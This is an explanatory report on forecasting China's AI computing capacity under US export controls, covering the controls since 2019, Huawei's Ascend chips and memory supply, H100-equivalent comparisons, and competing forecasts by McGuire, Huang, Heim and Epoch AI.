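# Forecasting a Rival's AI Capabilities When Sanctions Push It onto Different Hardware

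## What has been restricted and what replaced it

AI developers train and run their models on specialised processors. American companies, Nvidia above all, design the best of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of those designs. Since 2019 the United States has used export controls, legal limits on selling listed goods to a country or company, to keep the best processors and the machines that make them out of China. People often call these controls and the accompanying company blacklists "sanctions". Chinese developers have responded by moving a growing share of their work onto domestic processors, many of them from the electronics company Huawei. These differ from Nvidia's in memory, networking and software as well as speed. Anyone outside China forecasting its AI capabilities a few years ahead therefore has to estimate how many of these chips there are, though their makers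 publish little, and how well they perform in AI work.

### The controls since 2019

The restrictions began with Huawei. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, put the company on its Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to sell it controlled goods. TSMC could still manufacture chips that Huawei designed, so BIS widened its foreign direct product rule in May 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the wider rule covers any firm that uses American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American equipment and so fell under the rule. BIS also put SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, on the Entity List.

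The October 2022 rules applied to all of China. They put advanced computing chips on the control list and, according to Converge Digest, required licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers or chip production. The chipmaking restrictions depended on allies, because some of the most important machines are not American. Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and the densest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government blocks their export to China. In *Balancing the Ledger*, the Washington think tank CSIS argued that this should in principle prevent China from producing the two most advanced generations of chip, which the industry labels three and two nanometres. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC still has older machines and reaches roughly the seven-nanometre class by exposing each wafer several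 times.

Nvidia met the 2022 limits by designing chips for China that fell just below them. BIS revised the limits in October 2023, basing them on a chip's total processing performance (its peak arithmetic speed, adjusted for the precision of the numbers it handles) and its performance density (total processing performance relative to the chip's area). Nvidia responded with new designs, including a weaker chip called the H20.

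In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced packaging tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in leading AI chips. It also added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List, but not CXMT, the country's largest memory maker and its main hope for domestic HBM. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy American chipmaking tools.

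From 2025 Washington both tightened and loosened the rules. In January the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. Washington told Nvidia in April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, then approved the sales in August in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump offered to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25% going to the government. BIS followed in January 2026 with a rule for judging such sales case by case, according to the timeline in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

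For months after Washington permitted H200 exports, none shipped. Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, after Beijing had begun to grant its own import licences.

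Two figures from November show a clear gap between the chip sales to China that the US approved and the sales that took place. US officials approved the sale of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House committee cited in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Even at $20,000 apiece, which is probably too low, that would be only 120,000 chips.

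On 17 November, Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

As of early December 2026, China may not buy Nvidia's most advanced chips. It may buy the H200 under licence but is not receiving any from Nvidia. Renting has become harder too. Since 19 November, a BIS rule has required licences for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, and the same rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Huang, back in his post, is still arguing for sales. A forecast even two years ahead has to allow for another reversal.

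### How an AI chip goes together, and what China can make

The word "chip" covers several objects. The central one is the logic die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, which does the arithmetic. A logic die can measure no more than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power place two or more side by side. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so the yield, meaning the share of dies that work, drops steeply as dies get bigger.

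A logic die can compute only while it has data to work on, and HBM supplies that data. Manufacturers build HBM by stacking memory dies, and they connect the stack to the logic die through thousands of very fine wires. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wires that dense, so the logic dies and memory sit together on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that holds only wiring. Mounting them on the interposer is called packaging, and because it comes late in the process, one failure there can ruin both good logic dies and good memory.

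Packaged chips also need a network and software before a developer can use them. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which spend part of their time waiting for each other, so the network matters a great deal. A scale-up system is a group of chips with links fast enough to work almost as one machine. Software translates the developer's program into instructions for the hardware. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has had many years to mature, and Huawei's counterpart is CANN.

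| Step | Who does it in China | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | SMIC | Makes seven-nanometre-class dies without EUV machines; probably nothing denser than a five-nanometre equivalent before 2030 |
| HBM | CXMT, with a smaller firm, XMC | Output growing from very little; the product is about two generations behind the leaders |
| Packaging | Huawei's assembly partners | Works today, but Huawei's plans call for more silicon in each package, at yields nobody outside can check |
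| Network | Huawei | A strength: its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, against 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack |
| Software | Huawei | Usable, with a much smaller base of developers than CUDA |

Most of those judgements come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI and has published a detailed study of Huawei's chip plans. Although every step in the table has at least one Chinese supplier, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 still relied on foreign parts. When analysts took apart this chip, the Ascend 910C, which is used for both training and running AI systems, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean makers Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled foreign parts before the rules tightened and smuggled in others. The number of Huawei chips in 2025 therefore largely reflected what the company had managed to acquire, and was a poor guide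 to what Chinese factories could keep producing.

The next chip, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC. Huawei cut its two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, most likely to improve yield at SMIC. It also split the product into two versions with the same logic die but different memory.

The 950PR is for prefill, the first stage of answering a user, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but comparatively little memory traffic, so a chip with slower memory can do it reasonably well. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory, which suits it to the second stage, decode. In decode, the model produces its answer one small piece at a time and rereads its parameters from memory for every piece. Tom's Hardware describes the 950DT as the version for training.

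Outsiders disagree about what memory the 950PR contains. Huawei has announced its own HBM, which it developed with CXMT. But Epoch AI concluded that the chip probably uses something closer to the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops, because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. If the 950PR does use HBM, it competes with the 950DT for China's scarcest component, and Huawei can make fewer of both. Epoch AI's reading seems better supported, since it also explains how Huawei could start mass production of the 950PR early in 2026, when CXMT was making hardly any HBM, but the evidence is only one photograph and an inference from timing.

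Chinese buyers have adopted the new chips quickly. Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tuned its V4 model, released in April, for Ascend processors, and the resulting demand reportedly raised the price of the 950PR by about 20%.

### What there is to forecast

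"How far will Chinese AI have got by 2028?" is really four questions in a row:

1. How many chips will China make or obtain, counting imports, smuggled goods and machines rented abroad?
2. How much work will those chips do on real jobs, once memory, network and software have taken their toll?
3. What models will that work produce, given the skill and methods of the developers?
4. How widely can the country then use those models, for millions of customers or for large numbers of automated workers?

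Each answer depends on the one before it, so errors compound. A forecaster who has the chip count right can still be badly wrong about the models. The last two questions also involve competing uses of the same hardware, because a chip training a new model cannot serve customers with the old one at the same time. A country with an excellent model but too few chips to let many people use it is in a different position from one with a mediocre model and plenty of chips, although a headline about "the gap" would lump them together.

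Forecasters need a common unit for the first question, since an Ascend and an Nvidia chip are not the same amount of anything. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, after the Nvidia processor that went on sale in 2022:

H100e = number of chips × (peak arithmetic speed of the chip ÷ peak arithmetic speed of an H100)

The Ascend 950DT can perform about one quadrillion eight-bit operations a second, and an H100 can perform about two quadrillion. By this measure, a thousand 950DTs count as about 500 H100 equivalents (H100e).

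Chip speeds should be compared in the same number format. The Ascend chip performs two quadrillion operations a second on four-bit numbers, and comparing that with the H100's eight-bit figure would double the estimate of Huawei's output. Total processing performance, the measure used in the export rules, avoids this error because it multiplies speed by the number of bits. The Ascend scores about 8,000 in either format, and the H100 about 16,000.

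Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's depends heavily on the unit. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, so Huawei will make about a quarter as many. In H100 equivalents (H100e), the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, and Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even that may overstate Huawei's output, because H100e measures a chip's peak performance on paper and leaves out everything in the second question.

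Epoch AI publishes its forecasts for anyone interested in AI policy, while banks and market researchers sell theirs to investors and usually measure the market in dollars. Morgan Stanley expects a domestic Chinese market of $67 billion by 2030, and the brokerage Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of Chinese sales to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%. Dollar figures are hard to convert into computing power, particularly when scarcity is pushing prices up. Former officials also present forecasts to government. Chris McGuire (2025), who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, urged a House subcommittee to treat limits on chips and chipmaking tools as one of America's strongest instruments in its competition with China.

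Governments use forecasts of a rival's AI capabilities to decide which chips to license, how hard to press the Dutch and the Japanese over chipmaking tools, and whether to police rented computing. Bills before the Senate would give Congress a say over individual chip licences and have the Commerce Department track where chips end up (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Jensen Huang's argument for selling chips to China also relies on a forecast. He told lawmakers in December that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry, while his opponents reply that sales help China catch up (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

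The chip count alone can settle much of that argument. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, with more memory. If the 879,000 chips that US officials approved had all been H200s and had all arrived, they would have added about 879,000 H100e, almost exactly what Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026. An official who trusts that estimate would expect the sales to add about as much computing power as Huawei makes in a year. But if the official thinks Huawei is on course for several million H100e a year, the sales would add much less by comparison, and it might be reasonable to allow them for the revenue.

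## Three ways to forecast a sanctioned rival

Much of the argument over chip sales comes from forecasters using different methods. Some add up the chips China can make and treat the total as a limit on its AI capabilities. Others expect the restrictions to change what China can make, so they distrust any total that assumes present conditions will last. A third group looks at the models Chinese developers have already released and gives hardware little weight.

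### Counting the chips

*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) makes the fullest case for forecasting by counting chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published it a week after President Trump offered China the H200 chip. McGuire starts by claiming that China matches or beats the United States in everything else AI needs, including researchers, algorithms and electricity. If computing power is the one American advantage, a forecast of computing power provides most of what is needed to forecast AI capabilities.

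Like H100e, his measure counts chips by peak arithmetic speed, and he took the speeds from the product roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei both published in 2025. Huawei's chip numbers were harder to pin down, so he ran two cases. The first took the high end of public estimates, 400,000 chips in 2025, and assumed continued growth. The second doubled everything. For Nvidia he assumed growth of 50% a year, slower than the company managed in 2025. These are the results with the doubled figures for Huawei:

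| Year | Huawei's chips | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's share by number of chips | Huawei's share by computing output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 18% of Nvidia's | about 5% of Nvidia's |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | about 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | about 2% |

Huawei is catching up with Nvidia in the number of chips it makes but falling further behind in total computing power, because Nvidia's chips improve so much faster. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's when McGuire wrote, and the two companies' roadmaps put it at 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's chips get weaker for a while, since the Ascend 950 has about a third less peak arithmetic speed than the 910C before it. McGuire concluded that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, it would produce less than half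 of Nvidia's computing power. If four million Huawei chips equal 2% of Nvidia's output, the 80 million in that scenario would equal 40%.

Epoch AI's more recent middle estimate of Huawei's 2025 output is 800,000 chips, a figure McGuire had offered as deliberately high. McGuire's central estimate of the number of chips was probably too low by half, but the error made almost no difference to his conclusion. Epoch AI arrives at much the same share of computing output for Huawei in 2026 as he did. It also calculates that Huawei's share would reach only about 11% even if the company smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China makes in 2028.

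McGuire acknowledges that his comparison leaves out Google, whose own chips added roughly a third to Nvidia's computing output in 2025, and smaller Chinese firms such as Cambricon. It also uses advertised speeds without checking them. He expects that filling these gaps would make China look worse, which is probably right. But a bigger omission makes China look weaker than it is. The calculation covers only what one company makes in a year, while Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, smuggled in or rent abroad. A country that makes 4% as much new computing power as its rival can have much more than 4% as much in total.

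He also needs to link computing to AI capabilities. He cites the computing used for leading training runs, which has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If that growth continues, a developer whose supply only doubles each year will fall further behind, however good its researchers are. The link between computing and capabilities weakens if the growth stops.

### Expecting the rival to adapt

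Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, accepts that American hardware is better. In December 2025, in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, he called the United States "generations ahead" on chips. The following April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the country had a hundred times as much computing as anywhere else, a wider gap than McGuire's. His argument is about what a technically strong country does after losing its best supplier.

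This approach starts with the market. Huang's precedent is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. He argues that Western governments, thinking they had isolated Huawei in China, gave it a billion phone users to itself, and that Huawei used this scale to build an export business. He expects the same with AI chips, as Chinese buyers who would have preferred Nvidia buy from Huawei and their money pays for its next design. Huawei's expected jump in AI chip revenue in 2026 fits this account.

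Weak chips then matter less than their specifications suggest, because AI work divides well among many processors. China can "gang up more chips", Huang told Patel. Doing so wastes electricity, but China has plenty of it. He also said that developers trained most of today's models on Hopper, Nvidia's H100 generation, and that seven-nanometre chips are essentially Hopper. The second claim is loose, since Nvidia's last seven-nanometre chip was the A100 of 2020, one generation earlier. But the seven-nanometre Ascend 910C, which pairs two dies, reaches about three-quarters of the H100's peak speed, so his larger point holds.

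Patel objected that memory often limits AI work more than arithmetic does, and that Chinese HBM is far slower. Huang replied that Huawei is a networking company and can join its chips into one giant machine. Huang has a point, because every extra chip adds memory and so increases total bandwidth. But each chip also needs HBM, which is what China is shortest of.

Huawei makes a similar case for building better systems. According to Epoch AI, the company is trying to make its chips faster and reduce their idle time, an effort it calls "Tau Scaling". It plans to double performance with each chip generation up to 2028 and to sell a scale-up system of 8,192 chips. From 2030 it plans to stack layers of logic, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic two years earlier.

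A chip shortage also gives researchers a reason to use computing power more efficiently. Huang told Patel that most advances in AI had come from better algorithms, and that good computer science could deliver a tenfold gain, while the underlying chip technology improves by about 25% a year.

Critics raised a version of this argument against *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI progress speeds up drastically within a few years. They complained that its forecast of computing production almost ignored China. A week after it came out, Huawei announced CloudMatrix, a scale-up system large enough, on paper, to train and serve the newest kinds of model. The forecasters replied that they had estimated China's total computing, including domestic, smuggled and legally imported chips, and found it well behind through 2027. They added that CloudMatrix was about half as cost-efficient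 as American equipment and that American companies were investing four to five times as much. Their answer is good for 2027 but weaker for the 2030s, when China may have its own EUV machines, because an estimate of a country's total computing does not measure how fast its factories are improving.

Huang's case is weakest on growth rates. In December 2025 he said that China's chip industry had "doubled, doubled, doubled" while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30% a year, so China would catch up before long. Epoch AI's estimate puts Huawei roughly 25 times behind in 2026, a gap that would take about seven years to close at those rates. But Nvidia is growing much faster than the chip industry as a whole. McGuire's figures imply that its computing output roughly triples each year, so Huawei would fall further behind even if it doubled its own output every year.

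Patel also argued to Huang that if Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better, then losing them must hurt China, and Huawei cannot fully replace them. Huang answered that buyers without a better choice take the only one they have. His answer explains why Huawei's sales are rising, but it also implies that China ends up with less computing than it would otherwise have.

The remaining claim is about how much computing is enough. Patel was worried about models that can find and attack weaknesses in software, and Huang said China already had more than enough computing for that. Patel replied that no such threshold exists, since any extra computing helps to train a better model or run more copies of it. McGuire takes a similar position in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He grants that developers can combine large numbers of weaker chips "to a point", and says that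 what matters is their total computing power. Patel and McGuire have the better argument on training. Huang may still be right about particular uses, because a model good enough to break into a power company's computers does not have to be the best in the world.

### Starting from the models

The gap between the two countries' models is far smaller than any of these hardware gaps. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI research institute, concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed". Its main evidence is Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%. The percentage means little, because the scale has no natural zero. Under the usual rating formula, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model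 about 56% of the time.

The argument for starting with model performance is that it is what forecasters care about, and it already reflects every input, including ones nobody can count, such as smuggled chips, rented data centres and clever training methods. In December 2025 Huang said American models were about six months ahead and American chips were generations ahead. If he is right on both, chips have so far been a poor guide to models, and a forecaster might do better by projecting the current lag between models forward.

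But Chinese developers built this record largely on American hardware. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. So the small gap shows what Chinese developers can do with a limited supply of Nvidia processors. Projecting that gap to 2028 assumes that they will do as well with Ascend chips or keep finding enough Nvidia ones.

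Lennart Heim, a researcher on chips and AI policy, took an intermediate view in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 but thought the gap in computing would still matter a great deal. Training one leading model takes only a fraction of a country's computing, even in the United States. Heim compared chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products, supply a large market or try out many new designs. Similarly, a country with fewer chips could have a model as good as anyone's, yet have fewer leading developers and run fewer experiments and far fewer copies of the model.

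He described those copies as "virtual employees" and argued that the United States, with about ten times China's computing capacity, could deploy about ten times as many. His own chart gives the United States 77% of computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio closer to six to one, but the argument works with either figure.

Heim thought export controls might eventually affect the best models too, if training runs kept growing. Matching a single cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which is more than a third of all the chips Epoch AI believes Huawei made in 2025.

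His prediction has held up fairly well. Chinese models have stayed only slightly behind American ones, and the gap in computing power remains large. But the view is hard to disprove, because its supporters can say the controls are working if Chinese models fall behind, and that the damage lies elsewhere if they keep up. Testing it would take good figures on how many people and companies use Chinese models and what they pay, and those are scarcer than benchmark scores.

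### What each forecaster has at stake

McGuire helped design the chip controls, according to The Wire China, and he used his forecast to defend them. He argued that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That argument depends on Huawei being weak. He has kept the same position since. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), he called the November rule on rented computing "a positive step" and said that more work was necessary. Still, his evidence on chip quality comes from Huawei's own roadmap, and a company has little reason to announce that its next chip will be less powerful than its last unless that is true.

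Huang has more money at stake. He owns about 3.61% of Nvidia (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom*, 2026), and the company would earn billions from sales to China. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after leaks about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing to Chinese customers. Nvidia's board reinstated him later that month. He told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

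Nvidia's lobbying shows how an interested party can mislead with a reasonable number. While seeking permission to sell the H200, Nvidia gave the US government a report, seen by The Wire China, warning that Huawei could "satisfy global AI chip demand". Nvidia did no modelling for the report. It used estimates from CSIS, the consultancy SemiAnalysis and several Wall Street firms, and left out the difference in performance between its chips and Huawei's. Nvidia expected Huawei to sell a million AI chips in 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had told Congress that China could make only 200,000, a figure that suited his department, which runs the export controls.

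If Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 is right, Nvidia came closer. But the two were counting different things, because Huawei built many of its 2025 chips around dies from TSMC, and Lutnick meant what China could make itself. Heim drew the opposite conclusion from Nvidia's, arguing that Huawei would not have needed TSMC if it could have produced that many chips at home. He also supports export controls, and his view gives their defenders an answer whenever a strong Chinese model appears. But he published it while expecting Chinese models to catch up, so he was not explaining away a failed forecast.

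AI developers have a stake in export controls too. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the American developer Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls believe that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, which would make even a lead of a few months very valuable. Tighter controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Huang complained to Patel that such policies sacrifice a whole layer of the industry "for the benefit of one company".

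Stanford HAI has less at stake in the answer, but the companies whose models it compares have a lot at stake. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a model may rank high on Arena partly because it was adapted to the site, and that developers who can swap versions of a model outside the public record could distort the ranking.

### Where the forecasts part

Five questions separate these forecasts:

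1. **How many AI chips can China make?** McGuire expects the restrictions on chipmaking tools to hold Chinese factories back for years, while Huang expects output to keep doubling. Rhodium Group estimates that, if Washington enforces its controls strictly, the United States will have 17 times as much computing as Chinese firms in 2030 should Chinese chip production grow slowly, and only five times as much should it grow quickly.
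2. **How much computing can China get from abroad?** Rhodium Group puts the American lead in 2027 at about seven times if Chinese firms can rent from American cloud companies, and 12 times if Washington shuts off renting, smuggling and H200 sales. Both figures are far below the 25 that separates Nvidia's output from Huawei's, because they cover all the computing Chinese firms can use.
3. **How much work does an unfamiliar chip do?** McGuire compares peak speeds and suspects that Huawei's chips fall further behind in practice. Huawei is betting that large systems and better software can recover much of the loss.
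4. **How closely does the quality of models follow computing?** McGuire needs the link to be tight, at least over several years. Huang expects good algorithms to loosen it, and Heim thinks a shortage of computing does most of its damage outside the best models.
5. **How have similar forecasts turned out before?** Huang relies on Huawei's success in 5G, but a single case chosen by an interested party is thin evidence. Governments have restricted computers and chips before, and intelligence agencies have often had to estimate what a closed country could build.

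## How many AI chips the domestic supply chain can make

Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, so outsiders work the number out from the parts. An Ascend 910C or 950 needs two logic dies, several stacks of memory and a slot on a packaging line, and Huawei can finish only as many chips as the scarcest of these allows. A forecast of output that starts from the scarcest input is a bottleneck estimate. If the packaging lines have room to spare, the sum is:

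finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (usable memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The packaging yield multiplies everything because a failed package usually ruins the good dies and memory inside it.

Epoch AI estimates how many wafers American chip designers use by working backwards from sales. Nvidia reports its revenue, so Epoch AI can start from the chips Nvidia sold and divide by dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield. For Huawei, an analyst has to start from a guess at the number of wafers and multiply it by several more guesses. If four of these inputs are each 20% too high, the estimate of chips made will be about double the true number.

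### From wafers to logic dies

SMIC makes logic dies on round wafers 300 millimetres across. Leaving out a three-millimetre rim, a wafer has room for about 77 dies of 665 square millimetres, the size in the 910C, or about 137 dies of 400 square millimetres, the size in the 950. Some of those dies will contain a defect. If defects land at random, the chance that a die has none is

yield = exp(−A × D)

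where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Doubling the area squares the yield. A process that gives 50% on one die gives 25% on a die twice the size.

Epoch AI calculates an example value of D from Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these processors work, D is about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. At the same defect rate, 18% of the 910C's dies and 35% of the 950's would work.

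The 70% yield is only an assumption, so other values are worth trying. The brokerage Mizuho put the 910C's yield at about 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Blablová and Rahman cited reports of yields below 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC. The table takes each of these as the yield of a 665-square-millimetre die and applies the implied defect rate to the smaller die. It excludes packaging losses.

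| Basis | Defects per cm² | Yield, 665 mm² | Yield, 400 mm² | 910Cs per wafer | 950s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's phone-chip example | 0.26 | 18% | 35% | 7 | 24 |
| Mizuho's figure for the 910C | 0.18 | 30% | 48% | 12 | 33 |
| SMIC at the top of its reported range | 0.10 | 50% | 66% | 19 | 45 |
| TSMC | 0.02 | 90% | 94% | 35 | 64 |

In the first row, a wafer yields about three and a half times as many 950s as 910Cs. Each 950 has about a third less peak speed, so computing power per wafer rises by a factor of about 2.3. In the last row, it rises by only about a quarter. Large dies stopped making sense when Huawei could no longer use TSMC and had to rely on SMIC, which supports Epoch AI's guess that Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield. However, the 950 is made on a newer version of SMIC's process, and its defect rate could be worse than the phone chip's.

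The next input is the number of wafers. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at seven nanometres or denser by the end of 2025, 60,000 by the end of 2026 and 80,000 by the end of 2027. They called these figures conservative.

To make 1.5 million 950s in a year, Huawei would need about 6,500 wafers a month, or 14% of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025. This assumes 24 chips a wafer and the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI uses for Huawei. The same number of 910Cs would take about 23,000 wafers a month, or roughly half of that capacity. So with the 950's smaller dies, SMIC should be able to supply enough logic for well over a million chips even at very low yields. Patel and colleagues, using a different method, also expected logic to stop limiting Ascend production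 by the end of 2025.

Huawei's AI chips share those wafers with its phone processors, which are made on the same lines, and with Cambricon's AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* reported that Cambricon planned to increase production from 142,000 AI chips in 2025 to half a million in 2026. Patel and colleagues thought demand from phones would be manageable because Oppo and Xiaomi can still have their processors made at TSMC.

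JP Morgan was less confident. According to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, the bank expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 dies of about 700 square millimetres in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. By area, the 2026 supply would be enough for about 720,000 Ascend 950s, well short of the roughly one million that Epoch AI expects. But smaller dies yield better, and at the defect rate in the first row of the table, the same wafers would give about twice as much good silicon, which would more than close the gap. The supply of logic dies is probably not the tightest limit, though this depends heavily on a yield that outsiders can only infer.

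SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimated that processing a wafer takes about six months, and packaging and assembling the chip takes another two. TSMC processes a comparable wafer in 90 to 100 days. Much of the difference comes from the repeated exposures that SMIC needs because it lacks EUV machines. At eight months, a chip that Huawei finishes in December started as a blank wafer in April, so machines that SMIC installs in the second half of a year add nothing to that year's output. Multiplying year-end monthly capacity by twelve can therefore greatly overstate a growing industry's output for the year.

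### Memory and the two stockpiles

China has had much more trouble with memory, but for two years its stockpiles hid the problem.

Huawei built up a stockpile of logic dies by having them made in Taiwan despite the export controls. Patel and colleagues estimated that it received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. At two dies each, that is enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought the wafers for roughly $500 million through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out within nine months.

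The memory stockpile came from a delay in the rules. The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in those few weeks, out of 11.4 million it supplied in total. Other suppliers brought the stockpile to about 13 million. A 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips, close to the number the die bank could support.

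Once these run out, Huawei depends on CXMT for HBM unless it can get more from abroad. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), another SemiAnalysis study, estimates CXMT's capacity at about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, of which only about 5,000 went to HBM.

Making HBM takes two difficult steps. CXMT first has to make memory dies that pass a strict test, and Wang and colleagues assume that 35% do. It then has to thin the dies, stack them eight high and bond them without cracking or warping any. Wang and colleagues assume that 70% survive this step, for an overall yield of about 25%. They expect taller stacks to have lower yields. They also think CXMT may skip its current product for the faster HBM3E, which would make each stack more useful but might well bring yields back down at first.

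CXMT also has commercial reasons to hold back on HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a higher margin. A worldwide shortage pushed CXMT's operating margin to about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely on ordinary products. The prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT to commit 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they assume the government will push it to do so.

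### Where the 1.5 million chips come from

Epoch AI estimates 2026 chip production from the memory supply. It identifies four sources of memory, matches each to the Ascend model that can use it, and adds up the chips. The last two columns convert the chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by peak speed, counting a 950 as about half an H100 and a 910C as about three-quarters.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number | H100e each | Total H100e |
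|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, including some freed up by smuggling in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | 870,000 |

The total is slightly below Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000, probably because published speeds for the 910C vary. Huawei's chips average about 0.6 H100e each, while Nvidia's average nearly four, for a total of 23 million H100e. Huawei therefore produces a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

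The largest row, 750,000 950PR chips, has the least modelling behind it. The figure is a production target that Tom's Hardware reported, and Epoch AI checked only that CXMT made enough of the slower memory to support hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI noted that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is weak evidence for the total because half of it already came from Huawei's plans. Tom's Hardware expected full-scale shipments of the 950PR only in the second half of the year, and the eight-month production cycle leaves Huawei little time to recover from a bad batch.

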